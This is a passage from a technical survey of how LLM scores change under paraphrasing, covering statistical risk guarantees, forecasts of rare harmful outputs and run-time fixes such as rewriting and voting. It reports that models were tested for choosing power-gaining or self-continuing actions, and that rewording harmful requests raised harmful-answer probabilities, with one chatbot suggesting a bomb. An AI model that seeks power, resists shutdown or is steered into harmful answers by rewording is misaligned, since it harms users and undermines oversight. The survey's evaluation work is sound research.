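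Ordinary paraphrases cause drops of similar size. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), two sets of paraphrases lowered Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on MMLU from 56.7% to 55.5% and 54.3%. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports larger drops, of 6 to 10 points, for two 7-billion-parameter models on school science questions, even though some answers changed from wrong to right. None of these results shows how a current frontier model performs on the worst paraphrases found by search and checked by hand.

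### What each minimum can show

Ignoring noise, the lowest score in a sample of paraphrases is at or above the true worst score, and the paraphrases are usually tidier than real writing. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) prompts a model to rephrase each question "clearly and precisely", and *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) prompts its paraphrasing model to avoid negations. Both instructions help preserve the meaning, but they also exclude the muddled questions and stray negatives that people write.

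An adversarial search can overestimate or underestimate a model's worst score over natural wordings with the same meaning. If the search stays within those wordings, its lowest score is also at or above the true worst, though usually closer to it than the lowest score from a random sample of the same size. If the search goes outside them, its lowest score can be below anything a user would see. Suppose the true worst score is 40%. Eleven paraphrases might give a minimum of 55%, which is 15 points too high, while an unrestricted search might reach 10% by breaking words apart, which is 30 points too low.

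Ordinary paraphrases are therefore most convincing when they reveal a failure, and adversarial search is most convincing when it finds none. A bad score on a few ordinary paraphrases is strong evidence of a problem if it recurs on fresh runs, because the failure was easy to find. A good score is only mildly reassuring, because a wording that one user in a hundred would choose has about a 10% chance of appearing among ten randomly drawn paraphrases. An extensive search confined to natural wordings that finds nothing is better evidence of robustness than a good score on ten paraphrases. If a search does find a bad wording, the result proves little until someone has read the wording.

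## Statistical guarantees for phrasings not yet seen

A good score on a few sampled phrasings can give a quantitative statistical guarantee about performance on the rest, provided that each sampled phrasing is drawn independently and at random from the phrasings users will write.

### What a sample of phrasings proves

Take the worst-scoring share q of all phrasings of a case, for instance the worst 10%. A random phrasing falls outside this share with probability 1 − q, and n independent phrasings all fall outside it with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one falls inside is therefore

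1 − (1 − q)^n.

When that happens, the lowest score in the sample comes from the worst share, so no more than a share q of all phrasings can score lower still. Setting the expression to 95% and solving for q gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

RobustAlpacaEval has eleven phrasings, which gives a q of 24%, so up to 24% of phrasings could be worse than the worst of the eleven sampled. Reducing q to 1% takes 299 phrasings, since n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

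| Phrasings sampled | Share that could still score lower, 95% confidence | Same, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 24% | 34% |
| 59 | 5% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 4.5% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.15% |

The typical share is lower than these limits. If there are no ties, a twelfth phrasing is equally likely to rank anywhere among the twelve, so it has a 1 in 12 chance (8%) of being the worst so far. The chance that at least one new phrasing does worse than all eleven sampled ones grows quickly with the number of users. If 100 more people each word the request in their own way, it is 100/111, or 90%.

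The guarantee limits the share of phrasings that score below the lowest score in the sample, but not how far below they score. If that lowest score is 40%, the 24% of phrasings that may score lower could all score 39% or all score zero. The guarantee also applies to only one case at a time. A benchmark with 100 cases and eleven phrasings of each needs 100 such guarantees, and on average up to five of them would be wrong. For all 100 to hold together with 95% confidence, the share of phrasings that may score lower has to rise from 24% to 50%.

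RobustAlpacaEval doesn't meet the assumption, because GPT-4, not users, wrote its paraphrases. The 24% figure applies to a sample of the same size that does meet it.

When answers are either right or wrong, the lowest score carries little information, so it is better to count failures. If 299 random phrasings each get one answer and all the answers are right, the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. This rate includes failures from both bad wordings and unlucky runs, because each answer comes from one random phrasing and one random run. If one answer is wrong, the same conclusion requires 473 phrasings. With one failure in eleven phrasings, the true failure rate could be as high as 36% at the same confidence level.

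### Quantile risk control

A developer may care about the average answer, nearly all answers, or the average of the worst ones. *Loss* is a score for one answer that rises as the answer gets worse, here from 0 to 1. Suppose the loss is 0.1 on 90% of requests, 0.4 on 5% and 1 on the remaining 5%.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average loss over all requests | 0.16 |
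| VaR (value at risk) at 90% | The loss that 90% of requests do not exceed | 0.1 |
| CVaR (conditional value at risk) at 90% | Average loss over the worst 10% of requests | 0.7 |

The VaR is blind to everything past its cut-off, so it would still be 0.1 if the worst 10% of requests all had a loss of 1. The CVaR would then rise to 1. If Q(p) is the loss at quantile p, and β is the cut-off,

CVaR = 1/(1 − β) × ∫ from β to 1 of Q(p) dp.

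As β approaches 1, the CVaR approaches the worst possible loss. It is therefore a softened version of worst-case performance that, unlike the true worst case, can be bounded from a sample.

Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, bound all three measures in the same way:

1. Run the model on n validation requests and sort the losses from smallest to largest.
2. For each rank i, calculate a share b_i such that at least b_i of all future requests have a loss no larger than the ith smallest. The shares must hold for every rank at once with 95% confidence.
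3. Construct the most pessimistic distribution of losses that fits these shares. A future loss that falls between two observed losses counts as the larger of them, and one beyond the largest observed loss counts as the maximum possible.
4. Calculate the mean, VaR or CVaR of the pessimistic distribution. The true value is at or below this figure with 95% confidence.

The second step works for any distribution of losses because it uses only their ranks. The share of future requests with losses below the ith smallest of n losses follows a Beta(i, n − i + 1) distribution. For the largest loss, i equals n, so the probability that this share is below 1 − q is (1 − q)^n, the formula that gave the 24%.

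The third step shows why guarantees about the tail need so much data. Suppose 299 validation requests all have a loss of 0. A developer who uses only the largest loss must still allow for 1% of future requests having a loss of 1. That 1% is a tenth of the worst 10%, so the lowest CVaR at 90% that the developer can certify is 0.1. With only eleven requests, all with a loss of 0, the developer must allow for 24% of future requests having a loss of 1. Those could fill the entire worst 10%, so the certified CVaR would be 1, which gives no information.

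Snell and colleagues tested several ways of calculating the shares b_i on a model that detects objects in photographs. The table compares the tightest guarantee for each measure with the actual loss on test data.

| Measure | Tightest guarantee | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| VaR | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| CVaR | 0.419 | 0.207 |

The guaranteed upper bound on the mean is about 15% above the actual loss, while the bound on the CVaR is twice the actual loss. A high certified CVaR may therefore mean either that the model has bad worst cases or only that the sample is small.

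### Prompt Risk Control

A developer with 20 candidate prompts would normally deploy the one with the best validation score. That score may be high by luck, and luck tends to inflate the best score more when there are more candidates. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) treats such a choice as a set of hypothesis tests. The developer assumes that each candidate is too risky and keeps only those for which the data reject that assumption.

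Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, apply this to instructions that a developer puts in front of users' requests. The user of the method chooses a loss, a risk measure R such as the CVaR, the highest acceptable risk α, and δ, the acceptable probability that an unrepresentative sample leads to a false certificate. The method returns a set of prompts for which

P( R(p) ≤ α for every prompt p in the set ) ≥ 1 − δ.

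To find the set, the developer runs every candidate on the same validation requests, scores the answers, calculates an upper bound on each candidate's risk, and keeps the candidates whose bound is below α. The bounds have to hold for all candidates together, so the developer splits δ equally among them. With 20 candidates and a δ of 5%, each bound must hold with 99.75% confidence, and certifying the worst 1% from the largest loss takes 597 requests instead of 299. The developer can then use the same data to choose the prompt in the set that scores best on another measure, such as helpfulness, because the guarantee covers every prompt in the set.

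The certificate covers wordings that nobody has tested, because each validation request arrives in its user's own words and a future user's wording is one more draw from the same distribution. But a request that would fail in every wording adds as much to the loss as one that failed only because of an unlucky wording, so the certificate can't show whether rewording would help.

Zollo and colleagues' main experiment used Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, as a chatbot. One automatic model scored the toxicity of its answers and another scored their helpfulness. The aim was to keep toxicity at or below 0.05 for 92.5% of answers, with 95% confidence, using 20 candidate prompts and 3,500 requests. On test data, the prompt with the highest helpfulness score exceeded the toxicity limit, while the most helpful of the certified prompts stayed within it.

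The two prompts are very similar. Both tell the model that it is a helpful chatbot, but the first goes on to mention accurate information, wisdom and friendliness, and the second mentions positivity, knowledge and kindness. When a user asked how to sabotage a roller coaster, the model suggested a bomb under the first prompt and refused under the second. This exchange is only an illustration, but the two distributions of toxicity also differ on the test data. The certificate still doesn't limit how toxic the remaining 7.5% of answers can be.

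They ran three further experiments:

- **Average failures in code.** CodeLlama-7b wrote programs under a single fixed prompt, and the loss was 1 if all ten attempts at a problem failed. The team used 500 validation problems in each of 100 trials. The simplest formula, Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed failure rate, which is 5.5 percentage points for 500 problems. A refined version gave a tighter bound that stayed close to the failure rate on new problems.
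- **Uneven quality in medical summaries.** Falcon 40B summarised patients' questions for doctors. The risk measure was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every request has the same loss and close to 1 when a few requests have nearly all of it. Capping it at 0.33, with 500 validation questions, led to a prompt with more even results and a lower average score. The coefficient needs an average beside it, because a prompt that does equally badly on everything has a perfect Gini coefficient.
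- **A different population of requests.** The team had 40,000 scored requests of an ordinary kind, and 38,961 unscored ones from people who were deliberately trying to provoke harmful answers. They wanted to bound the median toxicity on the second kind.

The last experiment trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of request apart and used it to estimate how much more common each scored request would be in the hostile population. The method then keeps scored requests at random, with a higher chance for those that resemble hostile ones, and calculates the bound from those it keeps. A final correction allows for errors in the classifier. If some requests are 20 times as common in the hostile population, the method keeps only about one scored request in 20, which leaves much less data.

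The bound calculated without accounting for the difference between populations was 0.00078, and the actual median was 0.00083, so that bound failed by a trivial amount. The corrected bound of 0.01541 held, but it was nearly 19 times the actual median. The median also does not measure how toxic the worst half of the answers are.

### Tighter bounds

Much of the slack in these guarantees comes from the mathematics and not from the data. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, reduce it by counting how future losses can fall between past ones. If n past losses divide the scale into n + 1 bins, every way of distributing m future losses over the bins has the same probability,

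m! n! / (m + n)!.

Two past losses form three bins, and two future losses can be distributed among them in six ways, each with a probability of one sixth. The method moves every future loss up to the top of its bin, calculates the risk for each distribution, and takes a value that 95% of these risks, or whatever share the developer chooses, do not exceed. The guarantee covers the next m requests, such as the next 500, which is often what a deployer is responsible for.

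On photographs again, with 200 past losses, 500 future ones and a target of 90% confidence, the average gap between the target risk and the achieved risk fell from 0.309 to 0.066. The older methods had kept the risk within the target in all 1,000 trials, although 90% would have been enough. An earlier attempt to remove this excess caution kept the risk within the target in only about 84% of trials.

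There is not yet good reason to expect the same gain for prompts. Shi and colleagues tested images and emotion labels, using a setting, such as a threshold, whose loss never rises as the setting increases. A list of 20 prompts has no order that guarantees this. The bound for a single fixed setting does not depend on the order, so a developer could probably calculate it for each prompt and divide δ among the prompts, but this would reduce the gain.

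Farzaneh and Simeone also describe how to use fewer labels, either by testing in stages and stopping early or by combining many model-graded answers with a few graded by people.

### Forecasts beyond the sample

All these guarantees weaken when the number of future requests is much larger than the sample. If 1,000 random requests produce no failures, the failure rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, but a rate just under 0.3% could still mean nearly 300 failures in the next 100,000 requests. A stronger guarantee from the same sample requires an assumption about how the tail of the distribution continues past the worst request in the sample.

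Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make such an assumption. The team, mostly at Anthropic, start from the probability p that a query gets a harmful answer when the model answers it many times. A query with a p of 0.1% will usually pass a single test, so p carries information that one run doesn't. They convert it into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Then they take the ten highest scores among the evaluation queries and fit a straight line,

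log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, and a is negative. The worst of n queries should be about as bad as the level that one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives the forecast

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the score of the worst query by the same amount. Suppose that a is −2 and that the worst of 100 queries has a p of 0.1%. The formula divides −log p by 10 when n grows a hundredfold, so it forecasts a p of 50% for the worst of 10,000 queries, even though the behaviour looked negligible in testing.

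The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the tails of most distributions approach one of three shapes. The line fits one of them, the Gumbel shape, and the ten highest scores are often too few to show whether the tail has that shape.

The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores (a log-normal distribution of −log p), so ordinary queries largely determine its forecast for extreme ones. Jones and colleagues compared the two methods on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries to forecast results for up to 90,000 queries, or up to 500,000 when forecasting the chance of any harmful output. The table shows the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

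| What they forecast | Tail fit | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among all the queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with a p above a threshold, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance that any query gets the harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The tail fit also errs on the safe side more often, underestimating the highest p 34% of the time, against 72% for the baseline. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The probabilities in this test were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

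Forecasts were more accurate in a more realistic test, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each query at least 100 times and the researchers checked the answers for a telltale keyword. The absolute error for the highest p averaged 0.17, and the method correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

The third row of the table matters because small risks add up. The chance that at least one of n queries gets a harmful answer is

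1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If 10,000 queries each have a p of 0.01%, this is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

The experiment closest to ordinary use varied the system prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants with different jobs and personalities. In invented scenarios, the tested model then chose between two actions, one of which would give it more power or keep it running. The tail fit predicted the highest probability of that action with an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The gap narrowed, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18, when no tested system prompt had yet made that action more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The two methods were about equally accurate at forecasting averages over ten questions.

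The same method could in principle forecast the failure rate of the worst phrasing of one request, with p as the chance that a given phrasing fails. Eleven phrasings would be far too few, since the ten highest scores would be nearly the whole sample rather than its tail. Even with a few hundred phrasings, each would need many runs to estimate p.

### Rewording and the chance of a harmful answer

The cost of those runs is the main obstacle, and Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce it. They alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers often, and sample from that. Each harmful answer x then counts with a weight

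(probability that the original model writes x) / (probability that the unsafe version writes x).

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original model to write an answer, that answer counts for one thousandth. The estimates match those from brute-force sampling but take 10 to 20 times fewer runs, and 500 runs are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues used the method to measure the effect of rewording. They took 309 requests that a model should refuse and had Grok-3 rewrite each one 25 times without trying to trick the model. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the probability was about one in a million for a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes and 19% for one of its rewrites.

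That rewrite is the worst of 25. The one-in-a-million figure is hard to verify, because 10,000 ordinary runs would almost never produce such an answer. The 19% is easy to verify, and ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewrites with the highest estimates produce harmful answers sooner. This is strong evidence that a small model's behaviour on one wording of a dangerous request poorly predicts its behaviour on other wordings. It is weaker evidence about everyday requests, where bad answers are common enough to show up in a few runs.

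To predict the worst of n unseen queries, they use the share F(τ) of queries whose probability of harm is at most τ:

P(at least one of n queries is above τ) = 1 − F(τ)^n.

This is the same sample-size formula, with 1 − F(τ) in place of q. They estimated F from a random 30% of the 7,725 rewrites and found that it reliably predicted the other 70%, though they show this in a plot and don't give a numerical error.

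With 25 rewrites of each request, practically every request had some rewrites in both parts of the split. The test therefore covers new wordings of familiar requests, which is the situation of a deployer who knows what people ask but not how they will ask it. It doesn't cover new requests, which a split by request would test, and it doesn't predict which request has the bad wording.

If no evaluation query is above τ, the estimate of F(τ) is 1, and the formula predicts no risk however many queries follow. Estimating the risk then requires extending the tail with a fitted curve, as Jones and colleagues do. The method also needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to a commercial model.

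### Where the guarantees fail

A product's failure rate can rise without any change in the model, because users' wordings change. If the rate is 1% on last month's traffic, and a new kind of request that fails 30% of the time grows to a tenth of all traffic, the rate rises to 3.9%. Zollo and colleagues can correct for a known change when they have unscored requests from the new population and the right answer to any given request stays the same. Without data from the new population, they see no way to offer a useful bound. Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same source and did not test what happens otherwise. They note that adversaries may change their queries in response to the model.

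Independence can fail even when the traffic is stable. If 3,500 validation requests come from 50 people with habitual ways of writing, they contain much less information about other people's wordings than 3,500 requests from 3,500 people.

The certificate describes the losses of one model under fixed settings, so it no longer holds once the model is updated. Prompt Risk Control therefore works on a model behind a commercial interface only if the provider does not change the model unannounced. The sampling temperature used to compute the certificate must also match the one used in deployment. The effects of a prompt may not carry over even between similar models. In the earlier comparison, the answers of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed closely, but a new system prompt affected the two models in nearly unrelated ways.

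The scoring must also be accurate. If a judge model misses one failure in five, a certified failure rate of 1% corresponds to an actual rate of up to 1.25%, and the validation data would not reveal the error.

A guarantee that covers all users together can also hold while one group's phrasings fail often. Suppose 2% of users write in a way that fails half the time, and everyone else's prompts fail 0.5% of the time. The overall failure rate is about 1.5%, so a guarantee of "at most 2%" is true but of no use to that group. Zollo and colleagues stress that their guarantees don't extend to each individual.

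A deployer who can identify the group can sample it separately, as Snell and colleagues did when they bounded the CVaR for two groups of families in a dataset on school admissions. Bounding one group's failure rate at 1% takes at least 299 requests from that group. If the group makes up 2% of traffic, finding that many by random sampling means checking about 15,000 requests.

Even when the groups are unknown, the CVaR over the worst 2% of requests is an upper limit on the average loss of any group that makes up at least 2% of users. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, this limit reaches 1, the maximum loss, once 2% of all answers are wrong, so it helps only with a model that fails less often than that.

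Without an assumption about the tail of the score distribution, no sample can give a lower limit on the worst score above the bottom of the scale. A phrasing that one user in a million would write has a 0.03% chance of appearing among 299 draws, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of a million users will write it. A larger sample can still miss rarer phrasings. An adversarial search can't rule out a lower score either.

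### What a deployer can promise

A deployer can make guarantees about shares of traffic if it samples real traffic and includes the conditions in the guarantee. All figures below assume 95% confidence.

| Promise | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| At most 1% of requests like last month's get a failing answer | 299 random requests with no failures, or 473 with one |
| The same for each of five named groups of users | 459 random requests from each group with no failures |
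| At most 1% of the wordings people use for one important question fail | 299 wordings of that question from different people with no failures |
| The worst 10% of answers have an average loss below a stated limit | A certified CVaR, which can't be below about 0.1 with 299 requests |

The third promise is the only one in the table about rewording a particular request. It makes sense for a short list of questions where a wrong answer could do serious harm, such as questions about the dose of a medicine, but a longer list requires a lot of testing. Certifying 100 such questions together takes 757 wordings of each, or 75,700 answers.

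Each promise should name the model version, the system prompt, the settings, the judge and the period of the traffic, and the deployer should repeat the test when any of these changes. Repeated tests also need more requests, because twelve monthly promises, each made at 95% confidence, have up to a 46% chance of including at least one that is false. To be 95% confident in all twelve, the deployer needs 546 requests a month for the first promise instead of 299.

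A figure for the worst of the next million requests is a forecast and should be labeled as one, with its typical error beside it. Jones and colleagues suggest updating such forecasts during deployment by tracking the highest p among the queries so far. This would warn a developer that a failure was becoming likely, and would replace some of the assumptions about drift with data from recent traffic. A deployer still can't promise that a request will work however the user words it, or that a particular user will get a good answer.

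## Raising worst-case scores at run time

A developer who can't predict which phrasing will fail can still try to make the phrasing matter less. Run-time methods do this without changing the model's weights, unlike training the model to answer paraphrases consistently. The model can rewrite the request, answer several versions of it, reason before answering, or be given a better prompt. Some of these methods need labelled examples (cases with known correct answers), which a person with one question doesn't have.

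### Letting the model rewrite the request

Cao and colleagues had three Llama 2 models rewrite every phrasing the way they preferred, to get a better response, and then answer the rewritten version. The table shows win rates before and after rewriting.

| Model | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 5.42 → 1.05 | 19.52 → 9.48 | 43.54 → 27.38 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 4.83 → 1.32 | 23.97 → 10.82 | 52.05 → 31.40 |
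| Llama-2-70b-chat | 9.38 → 1.02 | 29.18 → 15.65 | 54.86 → 49.80 |

The average fell by 10 to 13.5 points, and the worst score fell to about 1 for all three models. The models mostly could not pick the better of two phrasings, which would explain a lack of improvement but not a halved average. The rewriting probably damaged the requests, for example by dropping details or adding requirements the user never stated. The largest model's best score fell by only 5 points, so some of its rewrites must have worked well while many others failed.

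Newer models do better, but the gains are small. In *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) used an automatic rewriter to revise questions before GPT-5.4-mini answered them. These were medical exam questions that GPT-5.5 had reworded in several styles, from simple everyday language to the precise language of an educated layperson. In one case, the rewriter changed "3 HIV medicines" to "three-drug antiretroviral regimen". The rewriter raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the style, and raised the worst style's score from 82.4% to 83.4%.

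The rewriter also adds standard guidance on how to reason, so the gain may not come from clearer wording. When Jin and colleagues put reasoning instructions in front of the unchanged question, accuracy rose from 82.6% to 83.4%, which is most of the gain from rewriting. They scored each style as a whole, so the figures don't show how many individual answers the rewriting corrected or made wrong.

Rewriting can do harm when the original wording was already good. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) tested document search with queries that a language model had reworded. The quality of the top ten results fell by 9.0% on a dataset with well-worded queries and rose by 5.1% on one with poorly worded queries. A simple rule for choosing which queries to rewrite avoided the worst losses but did not reliably beat leaving every query alone. Deciding when to rewrite requires predicting which phrasings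 are bad, which is as hard in document search as it is elsewhere.

Developers can also train a model specifically to rewrite prompts. In *TAPR*, Savolainen, Bastianelli and colleagues (2026) did this with reinforcement learning, using a judge model to score both the new prompt and the answer it produced. They report higher accuracy on factual questions and grade-school maths. The user needs no labelled data, because the developer trains the rewriter beforehand. A rewriter can also make answers more consistent by narrowing the request, as Xie and colleagues found with code.

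### Averaging over paraphrases

The second method that Cao and colleagues tried gives the model all eleven phrasings of a case and produces a single answer. They call it voting, although the model combines probabilities instead of counting votes. At each step, it calculates the probability of every possible next token under each phrasing and takes the average:

P(yᵢ | X, y₍<ᵢ₎) = average over x in X of P(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎).

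Here X is the set of phrasings, yᵢ is the next token, and y₍<ᵢ₎ is the answer so far, which is the same for every phrasing. The model picks a token from the averaged distribution, adds it to the answer and repeats.

| Model | Worst, no averaging | Average, no averaging | Original wording | Score with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 5.42 | 19.52 | 25.61 | 22.35 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 4.83 | 23.97 | 27.48 | 17.26 |
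| Llama-2-70b-chat | 9.38 | 29.18 | 32.23 | 31.36 |

The model answers from the same set X whichever of the eleven phrasings a user types, so it gives the same answer each time. Its worst, best and average scores are therefore identical, and the last column has only one score per model. Llama-2-70b-chat's worst score rises from 9.38 to 31.36, and its best falls from 54.86 to 31.36.

Most of that rise in the worst score would occur without any averaging. A developer could pick one phrasing of each case at random, run it once, and give that answer to everyone who asked in any of the eleven ways. The worst, best and average scores would again be identical, at about 29.18 for Llama-2-70b-chat. The effect of averaging is therefore only the difference between its score and the ordinary average, which is +2.2 points for the 70B model, +2.8 for the 7B and −6.7 for the 13B. With about 100 cases, gains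 of two or three points could easily be chance. All three models also scored lower with averaging than on the benchmark's original wording.

Averaging can help or hurt. Suppose, for example, the correct answer to the spam question is "Yes" and the model always outputs the most likely token.

| | Probability of "Yes", phrasing A | Probability of "Yes", phrasing B | Average | Answer after averaging |
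|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | "Yes", right |
| Case 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | "No", wrong |

Without averaging, phrasing A gets the right answer and phrasing B the wrong one in both cases. In case 1, the model is confident under A and nearly undecided under B, so averaging gives the user who wrote B the right answer. In case 2, it is confident under B, so averaging gives the user who wrote A the wrong answer. If the model sampled its tokens from these probabilities, averaging would raise the worst chance of success and lower the best, but the average chance would stay the same. Averaging can also favour a token that is not the most likely under either phrasing. If the probabilities of three tokens are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 under one phrasing and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 under the other, the third token has the highest average, at 0.4 against 0.3 for each of the others.

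Averaging takes much more computation than normal generation. For a request of 100 tokens and an answer of 400, the model normally generates 400 tokens. With averaging, it first writes ten paraphrases, about 1,000 tokens in total, and then calculates each answer token eleven times. That makes roughly 5,400 calculations, more than 13 times as many. The eleven calculations for each token can run in parallel, so the user's wait grows much less than the amount of computation. The developer also needs the model's probabilities at every step, which many commercial services don't supply.

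The test also used the benchmark's own checked paraphrases. A real product would have to paraphrase whatever the user typed, and paraphrases of a vague request may all be vague. Users who worded the same request differently would then get different sets of paraphrases, so their scores would no longer be identical. A fairer test would automatically generate paraphrases from each of the eleven phrasings separately and take the lowest of the eleven final scores.

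### Voting on finished answers

When answers are short enough to compare, software can run each paraphrase of a prompt separately and keep the most common answer, without access to the model's probabilities. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, tested this method on the Claude 4.5 models with 400 questions from each of six benchmarks. One extra call wrote all the paraphrases, the model reasoned step by step about each one, and a majority vote chose the final answer. They compared this with self-consistency, which votes over repeated answers to the same wording.

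On Claude 4.5 Haiku, the smallest of the three models, voting over paraphrases raised accuracy by 1.8 points compared with a single call (95% interval 0.9 to 2.7), and voting over repeated runs raised it by 0.9 points. Around half of the gain from paraphrases therefore seems to come from reducing run-to-run noise, and the rest from varying the wording. Answers disagreed on 27.4% of questions across paraphrases and on 22.8% across repeated runs, so repetition alone produced most of the disagreement.

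The gains were smaller for the stronger models on MMMLU, a version of MMLU in 14 languages.

| Model | Single call | Vote over repeated runs | Vote over paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 79.75% | 81.00% | 82.50% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 85.50% | 86.75% | 87.50% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 88.25% | 88.25% | 88.50% |

With voting, Opus answered one more question correctly out of 400. Haiku with voting still did worse than Sonnet with a single call, so a developer who can afford a stronger model should probably switch to it before trying voting. Kozodoi and colleagues measured average accuracy from one starting wording of each question, so their results don't show how much voting raises the score on the worst phrasing.

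Voting has a built-in limit, which *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) states as a theorem. If K votes are independent, there are m possible answers, and the most frequent answer leads the next one by a margin of γ in probability, the vote returns the most frequent answer with a probability of at least

1 − (m − 1) e^(−Kγ²/2).

As votes are added, the probability that the vote returns the most frequent answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose there are two possible answers. If a random phrasing gets the right one 60% of the time, a vote of eleven is right 75% of the time. If a random phrasing is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 25% of the time. Voting therefore helps on cases that most phrasings get right and hurts on the rest. The formula overestimates how many votes are needed. With a 60–40 split, it requires 150 votes to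 guarantee a 95% chance of returning the most frequent answer, but about 65 are enough.

Voting works badly for an exercise plan or a short story, because no two answers will be the same.

### Reasoning before answering

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, needs only one call and no labelled data. Romanou and colleagues tried it on Claude Opus 4.5 with three kinds of word-level damage: typos, missing function words and extra spaces. With it, the average drop in accuracy shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

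Reasoning improved accuracy overall. It corrected answers about 2.4 times as often as it introduced new errors, for a net gain of roughly two points. This gain is nearly as large as the drop, so a user with a damaged prompt may do about as well with reasoning as a user with a clean prompt does without it. But the user with the clean prompt can use reasoning too, and the gap between them hardly narrows. The 2.79-point drop is much smaller than the average drop of about 5 points for the same three changes in the main results, so the set-ups probably differ. None of the three changes is a paraphrase.

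Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes models less sensitive to paraphrasing. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, turning on reasoning made Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini 3 Flash more sensitive to the wording of a robot's instruction. It made GPT-5.1 less sensitive and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more so. In the Claude 4.5 tests, the model reasoned before every answer, but its answers to different paraphrases still disagreed on more than a quarter of the questions.

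The type of reasoning may matter. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that models trained to think before answering, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, recalled facts more consistently with thinking turned on, while chain-of-thought prompting made the Gemma 3 models less consistent. Consistent recall is not the same as robustness to rewording, but a model that recalls a fact consistently is probably less likely to fail when the question is rephrased.

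### Worked examples in the prompt

Developers with a few labelled cases can put them in the prompt as worked examples. Sadrieh and Štefánik placed four examples before every question and compared the results with ordinary fine-tuning on one template per dataset. The table shows the worst template's Rouge-L score, which measures how closely an answer matches the expected text on a scale from 0 to 1.

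| Model | No examples | Four worked examples | Fine-tuned on one template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.025 | 0.296 | 0.308 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.191 | 0.469 | 0.416 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 0.030 | 0.056 | 0.210 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.024 | 0.211 | 0.519 |

Worked examples beat this fine-tuning only on Qwen3-8B, which was by far the strongest model before any training. Even on that model, training on several templates did slightly better than the examples, scoring 0.485. The comparison favours the examples because they came from the test set, with their correct answers included.

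All four are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and the Llama models mostly failed to answer in the required format. Much of the gain from the examples probably comes from showing that format, so a chat model that already follows it may gain less. The examples also make every call longer, while training is done only once.

### Tuning a prompt for stability

Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, optimise prompts for accuracy but also reward those whose answers survive rewording. They measure this by the flip rate, the share of answers that change when a language model paraphrases the prompt. Their score for a prompt P is

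J(P) = λ₁ × accuracy − λ₂ × flip rate.

In each round, a language model proposes new prompts after seeing examples of the current prompt's wrong and unstable answers.

With equal weights, J is half the difference between accuracy and flip rate. If a prompt gets 80% of answers right and a paraphrase changes 10% of them, the paraphrase must get at least 70% right, since each change can lose at most one correct answer. Maximising J therefore raises a floor on the average accuracy of paraphrases. The floors in the table are calculated from the published accuracies and flip rates. Each cell shows the result of tuning for accuracy alone, then for both accuracy and a low flip rate.

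| Model and task | Accuracy | Flip rate | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 Maverick, does the chart support the instruction? | 63.3% → 52.7% | 30.9% → 3.6% | 32.4% → 49.1% |
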